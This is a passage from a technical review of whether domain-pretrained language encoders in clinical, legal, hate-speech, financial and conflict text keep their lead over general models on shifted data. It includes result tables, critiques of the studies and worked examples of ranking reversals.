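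To match RadBERT, a hospital needs far less of its own text than RadBERT was trained on. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that RoBERTa matched RadBERT's score at King's after further pretraining on about 5,600 King's reports, and RadBERT's score at the second trust after about 12,300. Even 1,000 reports appeared to help. Pretraining on the King's text took 11 to 59 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the model. The choice between published encoders matters much less for a hospital that can do this, but one that can't has some reason to prefer RadBERT for radiology reports.

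### Pretraining and testing on notes from one hospital

Many public clinical models and datasets come from MIMIC, a series of databases of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A model pretrained on MIMIC notes may do well on other MIMIC notes because it fits clinical writing in general or because it fits that hospital's writing habits. Finding out which requires testing the model on notes from elsewhere.

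In *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?*, Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) compared clinical and general versions of T5, a model that pairs an encoder with a component that generates the answer. Each version had about 770 million parameters. One clinical version, MIMIC-T5, was pretrained from scratch on MIMIC notes. Another, SciFive+MIMIC, started from general T5 and was further pretrained on biomedical papers and then on MIMIC notes. The general models included standard T5 and FLAN-T5, which was further trained on a wide range of labelled tasks.

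These are average scores over five training runs. The first three datasets consist of MIMIC text and the last three of biomedical papers.

| Dataset and measure | T5 | FLAN-T5 | MIMIC-T5 | SciFive+MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI, accuracy | 84.9 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| RadQA, F1 | 68.7 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 70.4 |
| CLIP, macro-F1 | 62.4 | 64.3 | 66.1 | 63.5 |
| HOC, F1 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 82.8 | 85.1 |
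| BC5CDR diseases, F1 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| NCBI-disease, F1 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 85.4 |

MIMIC-T5 had the highest score in each of the first three rows, but the size of its lead depended heavily on which general model it was compared with. It beat T5 by 1.9, 4.7 and 3.7 points, but FLAN-T5 by only 0.8, 2.8 and 1.8 points, and only the RadQA lead over FLAN-T5 was statistically significant. An evaluator who used T5, the weaker general model, as the baseline would have attributed about twice as many points to clinical pretraining.

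On biomedical papers, MIMIC-T5 scored below both general models, by more than 5 points on NCBI-disease, where BioBERT had beaten BERT. Each model was fine-tuned again on every dataset, so these losses reflect a mismatch between the pretraining text and the task data, not between the fine-tuning data and the data seen in deployment. The change of sign between the two halves of the table therefore doesn't show that gains from fine-tuning reverse on shifted data.

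Li and colleagues then tested the models on detecting stigmatising language about patients in clinical notes from another hospital system. The notes covered internal medicine, emergency medicine, paediatrics, surgery, and obstetrics and gynaecology. They report that the clinical T5 models did worse than the general ones on clinical domains outside their training text, and suggest that the clinical models are overfitted to the few clinical datasets available.

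MIMIC-T5's training makes this explanation plausible. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that the model's pretraining corpus had about 2 billion tokens and that the large version was trained on 38 billion. Training must therefore have repeated the same hospital's notes about 19 times, giving the model many chances to learn their templates and abbreviations. But MIMIC-T5 also differs from FLAN-T5 in its vocabulary, the variety of its pretraining text and its lack of training on other labelled tasks. Any of these could explain why it did worse elsewhere.

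The T5 results are a good reason not to assume that gains on MIMIC text will carry over to another hospital. But the gains on MIMIC text and the losses elsewhere come from different tasks, so the results don't establish whether the gains reverse on shifted data.

FLAN-T5 also did especially well on clinical tasks when Li and colleagues reduced the number of labelled examples. A hospital with few labelled examples should therefore test a general model like FLAN-T5, even if a clinical model scores higher on the full public datasets.

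### Test documents in the pretraining text

A model can overfit more directly when its pretraining text includes the test documents. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) used MIMIC-III discharge summaries to test what doctors could predict when a patient arrives. They removed the sections written later in the stay and had models predict diagnoses, procedures, length of stay and death in hospital from the rest.

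One of the models, DischargeBERT, had been pretrained on all the MIMIC-III discharge summaries, including the test patients' complete summaries, with the later sections that were supposed to be hidden in the test. Its AUROC for death in hospital, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 84.51, compared with 81.13 for BERT and 82.55 for BioBERT, which had not been pretrained on the summaries. Some of DischargeBERT's lead may come from clinical pretraining, and some from exposure to how the test patients' stays ended. Any gain from that exposure could not carry over to patients at another hospital.

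Van Aken and colleagues also tested BioBERT and three versions of CORe on notes from another source without further fine-tuning. CORe starts from BioBERT and adds a stage of pretraining in which the model is given one passage from the admission part of a record and one from the discharge part, and predicts whether they concern the same patient. The three versions learned from medical articles, patient records or both.

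The 1,118 new notes came from i2b2, a series of research competitions on clinical text, and were labelled with up to five diagnoses.

| AUROC for diagnoses (%) | MIMIC-III | i2b2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.08 | not reported |
| BioBERT, with extra training on diagnosis codes | 83.17 | 80.43 |
| CORe, articles | 83.46 | 81.46 |
| CORe, patient records | 83.41 | 82.31 |
| CORe, both | 83.54 | 81.15 |

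BERT has no i2b2 score, so domain and general models can't be compared on that dataset. The table shows that the more specialised models kept their lead over BioBERT, which was 0.24 to 0.37 points on MIMIC-III and 0.72 to 1.88 points on i2b2. However, the version that was best on MIMIC-III was the weakest of the three on i2b2.

The difference between the two columns doesn't measure a drop in performance, because the MIMIC-III score averages over 1,266 diagnosis codes and the i2b2 score over only five. Van Aken and colleagues describe the scores as comparable and conclude that the models transfer well, but the five i2b2 diagnoses could be easier or harder than the average MIMIC-III diagnosis. Scoring the MIMIC-III test set on the same five codes would have shown whether they are.

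### Biased language in New York and Boston

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) studied a task similar to the one in the T5 comparison in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*. Clinicians labelled short extracts as stigmatising, privileging (describing the patient in positive terms) or neutral. The fine-tuning extracts came from delivery notes at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, and the shifted extracts came from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries in Boston.

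The study includes two models of similar size, BERT-large (340 million parameters) and the clinical encoder GatorTron (345 million). GatorTron's macro-F1 was 0.96 on the New York test set but below 0.70 on the Boston notes. This is a large drop for a domain model, but comparing the two models would also require BERT-large's scores.

The drop may also be larger than a hospital would see in practice, because the two sets of extracts were sampled differently. Landi and colleagues searched for 55 terms that can carry a judgement, such as "noncompliant". In New York, they drew extracts at random, so common terms appeared more often. Thirteen of the 55 terms didn't appear in the New York notes. In Boston, they took five extracts for every term, so about 65 of the 275 Boston extracts contain terms that the fine-tuning data could not have covered. Scoring those 65 extracts and the other 210 separately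 would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar terms.

The remaining drop could reflect differences between specialties, since a word with an ordinary clinical meaning in one specialty can express a judgement in another. Landi and colleagues conclude that such models need fine-tuning for each specialty. However, the hospital, the specialty and the sampling all changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

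In the other direction, a model fine-tuned on the Boston extracts scored 0.71 on the New York ones, only 11% below its held-out score of about 0.8. Transfer looks better in this direction because the drop is smaller, but a model fine-tuned in New York scores 0.96 on New York notes, so the target drop is about 0.25. The New York hospital would be much better off with the locally fine-tuned model, even though that model's score drops more elsewhere.

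### Hospital notes from four periods

Liu, He and Huang (2024), in *Time Matters*, tested how time affects biomedical models. For diagnosis coding, they split MIMIC-IV discharge summaries from 2008 to 2019 into four three-year periods, fine-tuned on one period and tested on each of the others. They used equal amounts of data per period and repeated every experiment five times.

They ran general BERT alongside ClinicalBERT, BlueBERT and BioRoBERTa, but examined temporal effects only for the best model on each task, and reported them as changes in score. The results therefore can't show whether domain or general models hold up better over time. Selecting the best model first is reasonable for measuring how quickly a good model's score declines, but it leaves out models whose scores might have declined more slowly.

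The selected model's performance fell significantly for nearly every pair of periods, usually by more when the periods were further apart. Liu and colleagues compared each score with that of a model trained on the test period, so these are target drops, and differences in difficulty between periods can't explain them.

The same study offers some support for distance measures, which predicted performance poorly in GLUE-X. On the diagnosis task, the similarity of two periods correlated with the change in F1 at 0.68 when measured by shared words and at 0.86 when measured by vectors from MedCPT, a biomedical model. Distance may be more informative here because the task, hospital and type of document stay the same. The exact correlations are uncertain because the four periods give only 12 ordered pairs, which reuse the same data.

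The second task, marking protein names in biomedical papers, is weaker evidence about the effect of time. Liu and colleagues treated four datasets as four time periods, but two of them date from 2011 and differ in topic, one covering epigenetics and the other infectious diseases. Part of the decline must therefore come from the change of topic.

The third task, answering biomedical questions, suggests that a single event can affect how well models do on later data. Models fine-tuned on older questions did worse on recent ones, but models fine-tuned on recent questions did not generally do worse on older ones. Liu and colleagues suspected that COVID-19 was a cause, so they tested the models on COVID-19 questions alone. The model trained on the oldest questions scored 0.376 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording follows the reference answer, and the model trained on the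 newest scored 0.419.

Anyone who repeats this comparison with MIMIC notes should also check the dates of the pretraining text. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, so the pretraining data of a clinical model trained on it may include notes from the first two periods but not from the last two. If such a model loses its lead on later notes, this overlap with the older ones could be the reason.

### A second dataset with new fine-tuning

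Some scores in a Japanese study, *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* (Tsukiji, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), look like a small reversal. The study compared 17 models at marking clinically important phrases in case reports. Three of them use DeBERTa, a later variant of the BERT architecture. One is a general model, one is that same model further pretrained on 0.56 GB of medical text, and one was pretrained from scratch on the same medical text.

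| Mean F1 (standard deviation) | Case reports, main task | Public disease-name dataset |
|---|---|---|
| General DeBERTa | 0.755 (0.006) | 0.794 (0.018) |
| Medical DeBERTa, continued pretraining | 0.757 (0.004) | 0.788 (0.016) |
| Medical DeBERTa, from scratch | 0.758 (0.002) | 0.788 (0.027) |

The medical models are ahead by 0.002 and 0.003 on the main task, while the general model is ahead by 0.006 on the public dataset. Tsukiji and colleagues fine-tuned all 17 models on the public dataset before testing them on it, although they call this an external evaluation. Both sets of scores are therefore in-distribution, so the study can't show whether a model's lead would reverse on shifted data.

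The differences are also too small to rank the three models on either dataset. The public dataset has only 100 documents and 810 marked disease names. The general model's lead over the from-scratch medical model is less than half its standard error over the five runs. For the main task, Tsukiji and colleagues corrected about 4% of cases after a sample check, and they regard the top encoders as effectively equal.

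Running the models from the main task on the public dataset would also have been a confounded test, because the labels differ. The main task's labels include long descriptions of findings, such as a sentence reporting a raised antibody level, whereas the public dataset's labels cover only short names of diseases that the patient actually had.

In the study, the medical model trained from scratch matched a general model trained on more than 600 times as much text. A small corpus of suitable medical text can therefore be enough to train a competitive encoder. However, domain pretraining may not always help on held-out data. Tsukiji and colleagues cite earlier work on Spanish clinical tasks in which domain-adapted models did worse than general or multilingual ones.

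### Mental-health posts

The best-known domain encoders for mental health are MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa, versions of BERT and RoBERTa further pretrained on posts from Reddit's mental-health forums. In reported tests, they outperformed general models at detecting conditions from social media posts. Those tests used held-out data, so they don't show whether the models would also do better on another platform or in clinical notes.

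In-distribution gains do not appear on every task. In experiments with StressRoBERTa, a later model for detecting stress, MentalRoBERTa only matched RoBERTa. There was no gain to reverse on shifted data, and the case for choosing the domain model is weaker because any advantage would have to come from better performance on that data.

In the DECK experiments on detecting depression, RoBERTa was the best model in-distribution, with an F1 of 100% on one dataset, but its F1 fell to 13.1% on another. The comparison included only general models, so it shows that a drop this large can happen without domain pretraining, but not that a domain model can lose its lead over a general one on shifted data. If a mental-health model fails in this way, testing a general model fine-tuned on the same posts would help show whether the pretraining is to blame.

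A perfect score is also a reason to inspect the fine-tuning data. People describe depression in many ways, and some posts are ambiguous even to clinicians, so a model that makes no mistakes may be relying on an easier difference between the two classes, such as which forum the posts came from. Mental-health models can also respond unevenly to different symptoms, which an overall F1 score would not show.

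### Generative models

Without fine-tuning, a large general generative model can compete with a domain encoder, which complicates the choice of model. Agarwal and colleagues prompted Llama 3.0, a general model with 70 billion parameters, with the labelling criteria and six example reports.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | King's | Second trust |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 70B | 97.07 | 93.99 |
| RadBERT, no local pretraining | 96.25 | 93.59 |
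| RadBERT, pretrained on reports from both trusts | 97.13 | 95.85 |

Without local pretraining, RadBERT scored slightly below Llama at both trusts. With it, RadBERT matched Llama at King's and scored 1.86 points higher at the second trust. Neither version shows a reversal. The differences are uncertain, because minor changes to the wording of Llama's prompt lowered its validation score by up to 2.3 points. Llama needed eight large graphics processors, whereas the encoders needed one. Llama's main advantage was that it needed no labelled reports for training, although Agarwal and colleagues still needed labels to check its answers.

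In 2024, Dorfner and colleagues tested whether biomedical pretraining helps generative models. They compared biomedical and general models on medical data that the models had not seen, and the biomedical models did not seem to be better. This is a reason to doubt that a biomedical model will necessarily give better answers than a general one. However, they prompted existing models rather than fine-tuning each pair on one dataset and testing it on another, so their results can't show whether in-distribution gains reverse on shifted data.

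## What comparisons on legal, abusive-language, financial and conflict text have found

Outside medicine, the closest result to a reversal comes from abusive-language detection. A model with extra pretraining on offensive language scored slightly above BERT on the dataset used for fine-tuning, but below it on posts from other websites. With most other fine-tuning datasets, the same model kept or widened its lead. In a comparison on Ukrainian court decisions from different periods, the general models already scored higher than the legal models before the shift, so the comparison couldn't show whether a legal model's lead would reverse.

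### Ukrainian court decisions before and during the war

Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, fine-tuned models to predict from the facts section of a decision whether the court granted the claim, dismissed it or granted it in part. The 428,075 civil and commercial decisions came from three periods: 2008–2013, 2014–2021 (after the annexation of Crimea) and 2022–2026 (the full-scale invasion). Within each period, Ovcharov used the earliest 80% of decisions for training and the latest 10% for testing.

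Ovcharov compared XLM-R, a general multilingual encoder, with Legal-XLM-R, which was pretrained on 689 GB of legal text. Both come in a base size (278 million parameters) and a large size (560 million). The scores are macro-F1 averages over three seeds, after fine-tuning on pre-war cases only.

| Fine-tuned on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 | Drop to 2022–2026 |
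|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 | 27.2 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | 54.2 | 45.8 | 42.0 | 12.2 |
| Gap, large models | −14.0 | −8.3 | +1.0 | |
| XLM-R Base | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 20.3 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 49.1 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 11.2 |
| Gap, base models | −18.1 | −10.5 | −9.0 | |

The domain models were behind on the held-out data, so this is not a reversal. The large general model lost its whole lead on wartime cases, but the legal model's 1.0-point advantage there is only about half its standard error over seeds (1.8 points), too small to establish which of the two is better. The smaller general model did best of the four on wartime cases.

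The legal models' smaller drops are weak evidence of robustness. The three outcomes are about equally common in the wartime data, so random guessing would score about 33, and a model that starts at 54 can drop less before reaching chance than one that starts at 68. Ovcharov acknowledges the lower starting point but still suggests that legal pretraining makes representations more stable over time.

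The target drop, which compares each model with the same model fine-tuned on wartime cases, gives a less favourable picture:

| | Fine-tuned and tested on 2022–2026 | Fine-tuned on 2008–2013, tested on 2022–2026 | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 59.1 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| Legal-XLM-R Large | 56.2 | 42.0 | 14.2 |
| XLM-R Base | 60.3 | 46.9 | 13.4 |
| Legal-XLM-R Base | 56.3 | 37.9 | 18.4 |

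By this measure, the large legal model's advantage in robustness falls from 15.0 points to 3.9, and the base legal model does worse than its general counterpart. Legal pretraining does not consistently make the models more robust to the change of period.

Legal pretraining helped even less in the other direction. When Ovcharov fine-tuned the large models on wartime cases and tested them on pre-war ones, XLM-R scored 68.6 and Legal-XLM-R scored 50.6, widening the general model's lead from 2.9 points to 18.0. Someone classifying older decisions would have a clear reason to prefer the general model.

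Several weaknesses limit what the study can show:

- **A simple baseline did far better.** A classifier based on word counts scored 86.5 on pre-war cases, 18 points above XLM-R Large. Ovcharov reports a drop of 27.9 points for this kind of classifier, which would leave it at about 59 on wartime cases, ahead of all four encoders. It reads the full text, whereas the encoders read at most 512 tokens. It may also pick up explicit outcome phrases, in which case the task partly measures whether a model can find the answer in the text.
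- **The in-period scores disagree.** One table gives the large models 68.2 and 54.2 on pre-war cases, while another gives 67.1 and 56.4. Both are described as averages over three seeds. The general model leads either way, by 14.0 or 10.7 points.
- **The legal text may be a poor match.** Ovcharov notes that the pretraining corpus is mostly in English. The result therefore says little about a model pretrained on Ukrainian law.
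- **The explanation doesn't fully fit the data.** Ovcharov attributes the drop partly to new criminal charges such as collaboration, but the dataset contains only civil and commercial cases.

The study is also a single-author preprint. A program assigned its labels by searching the rulings for set phrases. Ovcharov cites a check of 273 documents, but labeling errors could still be more common in one period than another.

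Training on newer labels made a much larger difference than the choice between the large models. Ovcharov continued fine-tuning the pre-war models on the second period and then the third, which raised XLM-R Large's wartime score by 19.0 points and Legal-XLM-R Large's by 16.8. The general model's pre-war score also rose by 1.8 points, while the legal model's fell by 5.6. Ovcharov concludes that legal models are unsuitable for this kind of updating, but two seeds are limited evidence for that, especially since the legal model's pre-war scores had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across seeds before the updates.

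XLM-R Base also scored higher when Ovcharov fine-tuned it on labelled Swiss federal court decisions before the Ukrainian ones. It gained 4.2 points on pre-war cases and 3.2 on wartime ones. The wartime gain has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it is uncertain whether the benefit carried over to these cases.

### Held-out gains from US court opinions

Domain pretraining can still help a much newer general model. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) started from ModernBERT, an encoder trained on about 500 times as much text as BERT. They continued its pretraining on 8.3 million US court opinions and released the resulting models as CaseLawModernBERT. Their tests included SCOTUS, in which a model sorts Supreme Court opinions into 14 issue areas, and CaseHOLD, in which it chooses the correct statement of a court's holding from several options.

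| Score over five seeds, with 95% interval | ModernBERT | CaseLawModernBERT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTUS, base size | 65.3 ± 0.8 | 67.5 ± 0.9 | +2.2 |
| SCOTUS, large size | 68.6 ± 1.2 | 69.3 ± 1.1 | +0.7 |
| CaseHOLD, base size | 74.8 ± 0.3 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | +1.3 |
| CaseHOLD, large size | 76.9 ± 0.7 | 78.6 ± 0.1 | +1.7 |

All the gains except the 0.7 points on SCOTUS were statistically significant. The intervals cover only variation between seeds. The SCOTUS scores above are labelled micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all classes. The macro-F1 gaps are similar, at 1.8 and 0.6 points.

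The legal model lost much of its advantage on SCOTUS when the models could process more of each opinion. With a limit of 512 tokens, it led by 4.7 points in the base size and 4.0 in the large size. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, those leads fell to 2.2 and 0.7. Testing on truncated documents may therefore overstate the value of legal pretraining to a court that can process them whole.

These results cannot show how the models perform on shifted data, because there is no shifted test set. Stammbach and Henderson did find a sign of a possible reversal when they had the models fill in missing legal terms. In the large size, training on US opinions raised the share of US terms guessed correctly on the first try from 0.53 to 0.62, but lowered the share for terms from the European Court of Human Rights from 0.52 to 0.47.

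That loss reflects a pretraining mismatch, so it doesn't show whether the held-out gains would reverse. Stammbach and Henderson expect worse performance on tasks not closely connected to US opinions, but did not test this.

The amount of labelled data may also affect the size of a domain model's lead. In *Legal Transformer Models May Not Always Help*, Geng, Lebret and Aberer (2021) tested BERT and LEGAL-BERT on assigning subject labels to EU laws. With 45,000 training documents, BERT had an F1 of 0.72 and LEGAL-BERT 0.73. With 4,500, BERT scored 0.15 and LEGAL-BERT scored 0.03 higher. The comparison is inconclusive because it used one seed and had no shifted test set, but it suggests that a lead measured with few labels could shrink with more, even if the text comes from the same source.

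### HateBERT on familiar and unfamiliar platforms

Hate-speech researchers were well aware of large performance drops on new datasets before most of these comparisons. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes earlier tests in which fine-tuned BERT lost 2 to 30 points of macro-F1 on other datasets. Those figures are only for a general model, not a domain-specific one.

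HateBERT allows a nearly matched comparison, because its developers continued BERT's own pretraining. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *HateBERT*, used Reddit comments from communities banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They report that the resulting model beat BERT on all three datasets they used for fine-tuning and testing. The scores for two of these datasets are:

| Macro-F1 on held-out data | BERT | HateBERT | Gap |
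|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive language | 80.3 | 80.9 | +0.6 |
| AbusEval, abusive language | 72.7 | 76.5 | +3.8 |

OffensEval and AbusEval contain the same tweets with different labels. In OffensEval, any profanity counts as offensive, while AbusEval's narrower definition requires an insult aimed at a person or group. HateBERT's lead is over six times as large on AbusEval.

Caselli and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on datasets they weren't fine-tuned on. They suggest that how well a model transfers depends on whether the datasets label compatible kinds of language. HateBERT's leads on held-out data, described above, don't establish whether it stays ahead on a different dataset.

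Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022), in *Cross-Platform and Cross-Domain Abusive Language Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared HateBERT with ordinary BERT on platforms mostly new to both. They fine-tuned BERT on labelled texts from Wikipedia, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. The table shows macro-F1 on eight other datasets, first with the original proportions of abusive and normal texts and then with equal numbers of each.

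| Test data | HateBERT | BERT | Gap | Gap with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 66.9 | 64.3 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| HateCheck (constructed sentences) | 57.9 | 59.0 | −1.1 | +6.2 |
| YouTube and Reddit | 70.8 | 71.9 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Twitter and Facebook | 52.4 | 54.0 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 67.7 | −3.9 | −11.0 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 74.9 | 78.9 | −4.0 | −14.8 |
| Fox News comments | 55.6 | 62.6 | −7.0 | −7.3 |
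| Gab | 50.4 | 59.1 | −8.7 | −27.8 |
| Average | 61.6 | 64.7 | −3.1 | −7.4 |

The original table lists HateBERT's macro-F1 on Fox News as 63.8, which appears to be a misprint. The accuracy and the F1 for abusive comments in the same row imply a macro-F1 of about 55.6, which also fits the printed average. With that correction, HateBERT scores highest only on Reddit, the source of its pretraining text.

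Even HateBERT's lead on Reddit depends on how common abuse is in the test set. Only 18.5% of the original Reddit texts were abusive, and the lead disappeared when Khondaker and colleagues balanced the abusive and non-abusive classes. On HateCheck, the same change turned HateBERT's small deficit into a 6.2-point lead.

Khondaker and colleagues' comparison of BERT and HateBERT cannot show whether an in-distribution gain reversed on shifted data, because they report scores on held-out data from the fine-tuning platforms for BERT but not for HateBERT. They also did not fine-tune the two models on the same labelled data, and they used Stormfront as a validation set when developing the BERT baseline.

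The difference in fine-tuning data also weakens the paper's explanation for HateBERT's lower average, which is that varied data matters more than a large amount from one platform. The explanation rests on HateBERT's pretraining on nearly 1.5 million Reddit messages, but those were unlabelled, while the BERT baseline's fine-tuning drew on a collection of about 269,000 labelled texts. Fine-tuning HateBERT on the same collection would show whether its pretraining was the problem.

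### BERT and fBERT across six datasets

A more complete comparison is between BERT and fBERT, a BERT-type model pretrained on offensive language. Hong and Gauch (2023), in *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge*, fine-tuned both models separately on each of six datasets, then tested every fine-tuned model on all six. They used three seeds and measured F1 for the hateful or offensive class. The cross-platform scores below are averages that exclude test sets from the same platform as the fine-tuning data.

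| Fine-tuning data | BERT, same dataset | fBERT, same dataset | Gap | BERT, other platforms | fBERT, other platforms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (Twitter) | 0.922 | 0.929 | +0.007 | 0.669 | 0.629 | −0.040 |
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | 0.902 | 0.922 | +0.020 | 0.701 | 0.742 | +0.041 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 0.692 | 0.715 | +0.023 | 0.665 | 0.712 | +0.047 |
| Offensive Reddit | 0.931 | 0.936 | +0.005 | 0.617 | 0.618 | +0.001 |
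| Razavi (Usenet and others) | 0.866 | 0.881 | +0.015 | 0.718 | 0.783 | +0.065 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 0.896 | 0.894 | −0.002 | 0.555 | 0.591 | +0.036 |

The conclusion depends on the dataset. The Founta scores meet the definition of a reversal. With Kaggle, Kumar and Razavi, fBERT's lead widened, and with Offensive Reddit it narrowed to almost nothing. Waseem and Hovy showed the opposite of a reversal, with the general model nominally ahead on the held-out data and fBERT ahead elsewhere.

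Two of the other rows probably contain errors. The scores for fBERT on Founta, Razavi, and Waseem and Hovy are identical whether it is fine-tuned on Kumar or Kaggle. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the widened lead for Kumar is not reliable evidence. In the last row, Hong and Gauch report an average of 0.526 for fBERT, but their individual scores average 0.591, the figure used here.

The Founta reversal is far from established. Fine-tuning and testing on Founta gave fBERT a lead of only 0.007, and Hong and Gauch do not report how much the scores varied between seeds. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, a 2024 study, reports scores on one collection of tweets that range from 0.454 to 0.930 for BERT and from 0.454 to 0.928 for HateBERT, apparently depending partly on the seed. The repeated low value suggests that some runs failed and gave every tweet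 the same label. One such failure among three runs would lower an average of 0.92 to about 0.76.

Hong and Gauch also trained the models to recognise emotions alongside hate speech, using either six emotion categories or 28 classes, and these experiments modestly support the Founta result. In both versions, fBERT was 0.004 ahead on Founta's own test set and behind on the average for other platforms. The result therefore had the same direction in all three experiments, but they share the same Founta data and seeds, so they are not independent confirmations.

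Two test sets account for fBERT's entire deficit on other platforms:

| Fine-tuned on Founta, tested on | BERT | fBERT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.800 | 0.796 | −0.004 |
| Kumar | 0.470 | 0.377 | −0.093 |
| Offensive Reddit | 0.734 | 0.743 | +0.009 |
| Razavi | 0.672 | 0.600 | −0.072 |

Kumar's labels cover open and covert aggression, whereas Founta's cover hate speech and offensive language. A model fine-tuned on Founta could miss covert aggression because Founta's labels don't cover it. The limitation with Razavi is the small sample, since Hong and Gauch used only 964 of its texts, split between training and testing.

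The decision threshold may also have contributed. Hong and Gauch gave each dataset equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. After fine-tuning on Founta, BERT's average on other platforms was almost the same, at 0.669. fBERT's score of 0.377 on Kumar could result from flagging only a quarter of the aggressive posts, with about 80% of its flags correct. If so, lowering its threshold might restore its lead. Comparing the models' AUROC would help show whether fBERT separates the posts less well.

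### Monthly shifts in financial text

Financial text suits a month-by-month comparison because the companies and events it covers change quickly. An evaluator can fine-tune BERT and FinBERT, its financial counterpart, on posts or news from one month, then test both on held-out text from that month and on text from later months. Each pairing of a training month with a later month gives four scores, one for each model in each of the two months.

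The same-month score has to come from held-out text, whereas "in-sample" in finance often means the data used to fit a model.

Averages over many months can also hide reversals. In an invented example, FinBERT leads by 2 points on held-out text in every month. On later text, it leads by 5 points in half of the comparisons and trails by 3 in the other half. Its average lead on later text is 1 point, which shows a smaller lead but not the reversals. Reporting the gap for each pair of months would show them, and could show whether they cluster around a market event.

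### Conflict events from 2017 onwards

The conflict study *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that the domain model did better on later events. ConfliBERT, which its developers pretrained on text about conflict and political violence, scored 79.34% on events from 2017 onwards. Confli-mBERT, a version of ModernBERT fine-tuned for the same task, scored 75.46%. Most of ConfliBERT's 3.88-point lead came from rare types of event.

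The result is inconclusive because the study has no test set from the same period as the fine-tuning data. It is still useful to someone who needs to classify later events of the same kind.

The two models also differ in more than conflict pretraining, so the 3.88 points don't measure the effect of that pretraining alone. A closer match would be ModernBERT with continued pretraining on conflict text, as Stammbach and Henderson did with court opinions.

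The domain model's lead depends mostly on rare events, so it could change with the mix of events. Suppose the two models are equally accurate on common events, but the domain model is 38.8 points more accurate on rare types, which make up 10% of the test set. Its overall lead is then 3.88 points. If rare types made up 2% of another organisation's reports, the lead would fall to about 0.8 points.

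## Why the better model on held-out data can become the worse one

A domain model can lose its lead over a general model on shifted data even if it handles each kind of text as well as before. This happens when it is better than the general model on some kinds of text and worse on others, and the shifted data contain more of the text it is worse on. The best-supported reason for such differences is pretraining on a narrow range of writing. Unsuitable vocabularies, overfitting to rare classes, shortcuts and damage from fine-tuning could also contribute, but most of the evidence for these comes from in-distribution tests or image models.

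### How a change of mix reverses the ranking

Suppose a domain model is 4 points more accurate than a general model on specialist prose and 6 points less accurate on lay prose. Accuracy is an average over texts, so the overall gap is the average of these two gaps, weighted by how common each kind of text is. If w is the share of specialist prose, then:

overall gap = 4w − 6(1 − w) = 10w − 6

| Specialist prose | Lay prose | Overall gap in accuracy |
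|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +2.0 points |
| 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | −3.0 points |

If the first row describes the held-out set and the last row describes the shifted set, the models' ranking reverses, even though each model's performance on each kind of text stays the same.

An evaluator should check for this cause first, because the check needs no further training. The change in the overall gap has two parts:

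change in gap = Σ (w′ − w) · g + Σ w′ · (g′ − g)

For each kind of text, w is its share of the held-out set and g is the gap on it, and w′ and g′ are the same quantities for the shifted set. The first sum is the effect of the new mix, and the second is the effect of changes within each kind. In the example, the new mix accounts for a fall of 5 points. If the observed gap on the shifted set were −8 instead of −3, the new mix would account for only half of the 10-point fall, and the evaluator would have to look for another cause for the rest.

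The held-out set may contain too little lay prose for a firm forecast. If 200 of 1,000 held-out texts are lay prose, and exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the texts of each kind, the forecast of −3.0 has a 95% interval of about −6.8 to +0.8.

Macro-F1 doesn't follow this rule, because it is not an average over texts. A false positive on one kind of text lowers precision for the whole set, by an amount that depends on how many true positives the other kinds contribute. In an invented example, two websites each supply 1,000 posts, of which 900 are positive on site A and 100 on site B. The general model labels everything from site A positive and everything from site B negative. The domain model correctly labels 85% of the posts in each site's common class and 60% of those in its rare class.

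| | Site A | Site B | Both sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model, macro-F1 | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.825 |
| General model, macro-F1 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.900 |
| Gap in macro-F1 | +0.178 | +0.178 | −0.075 |
| Gap in accuracy | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.075 |

The domain model has the higher macro-F1 on each site but the lower macro-F1 on the two combined. This is possible because the combined macro-F1 is not a weighted average of the site scores. To forecast macro-F1 for a new mix of texts, the evaluator should reweight the counts of right and wrong answers for each kind of text and class, then calculate macro-F1 from the new totals.

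### Pretraining text that is far from the new data

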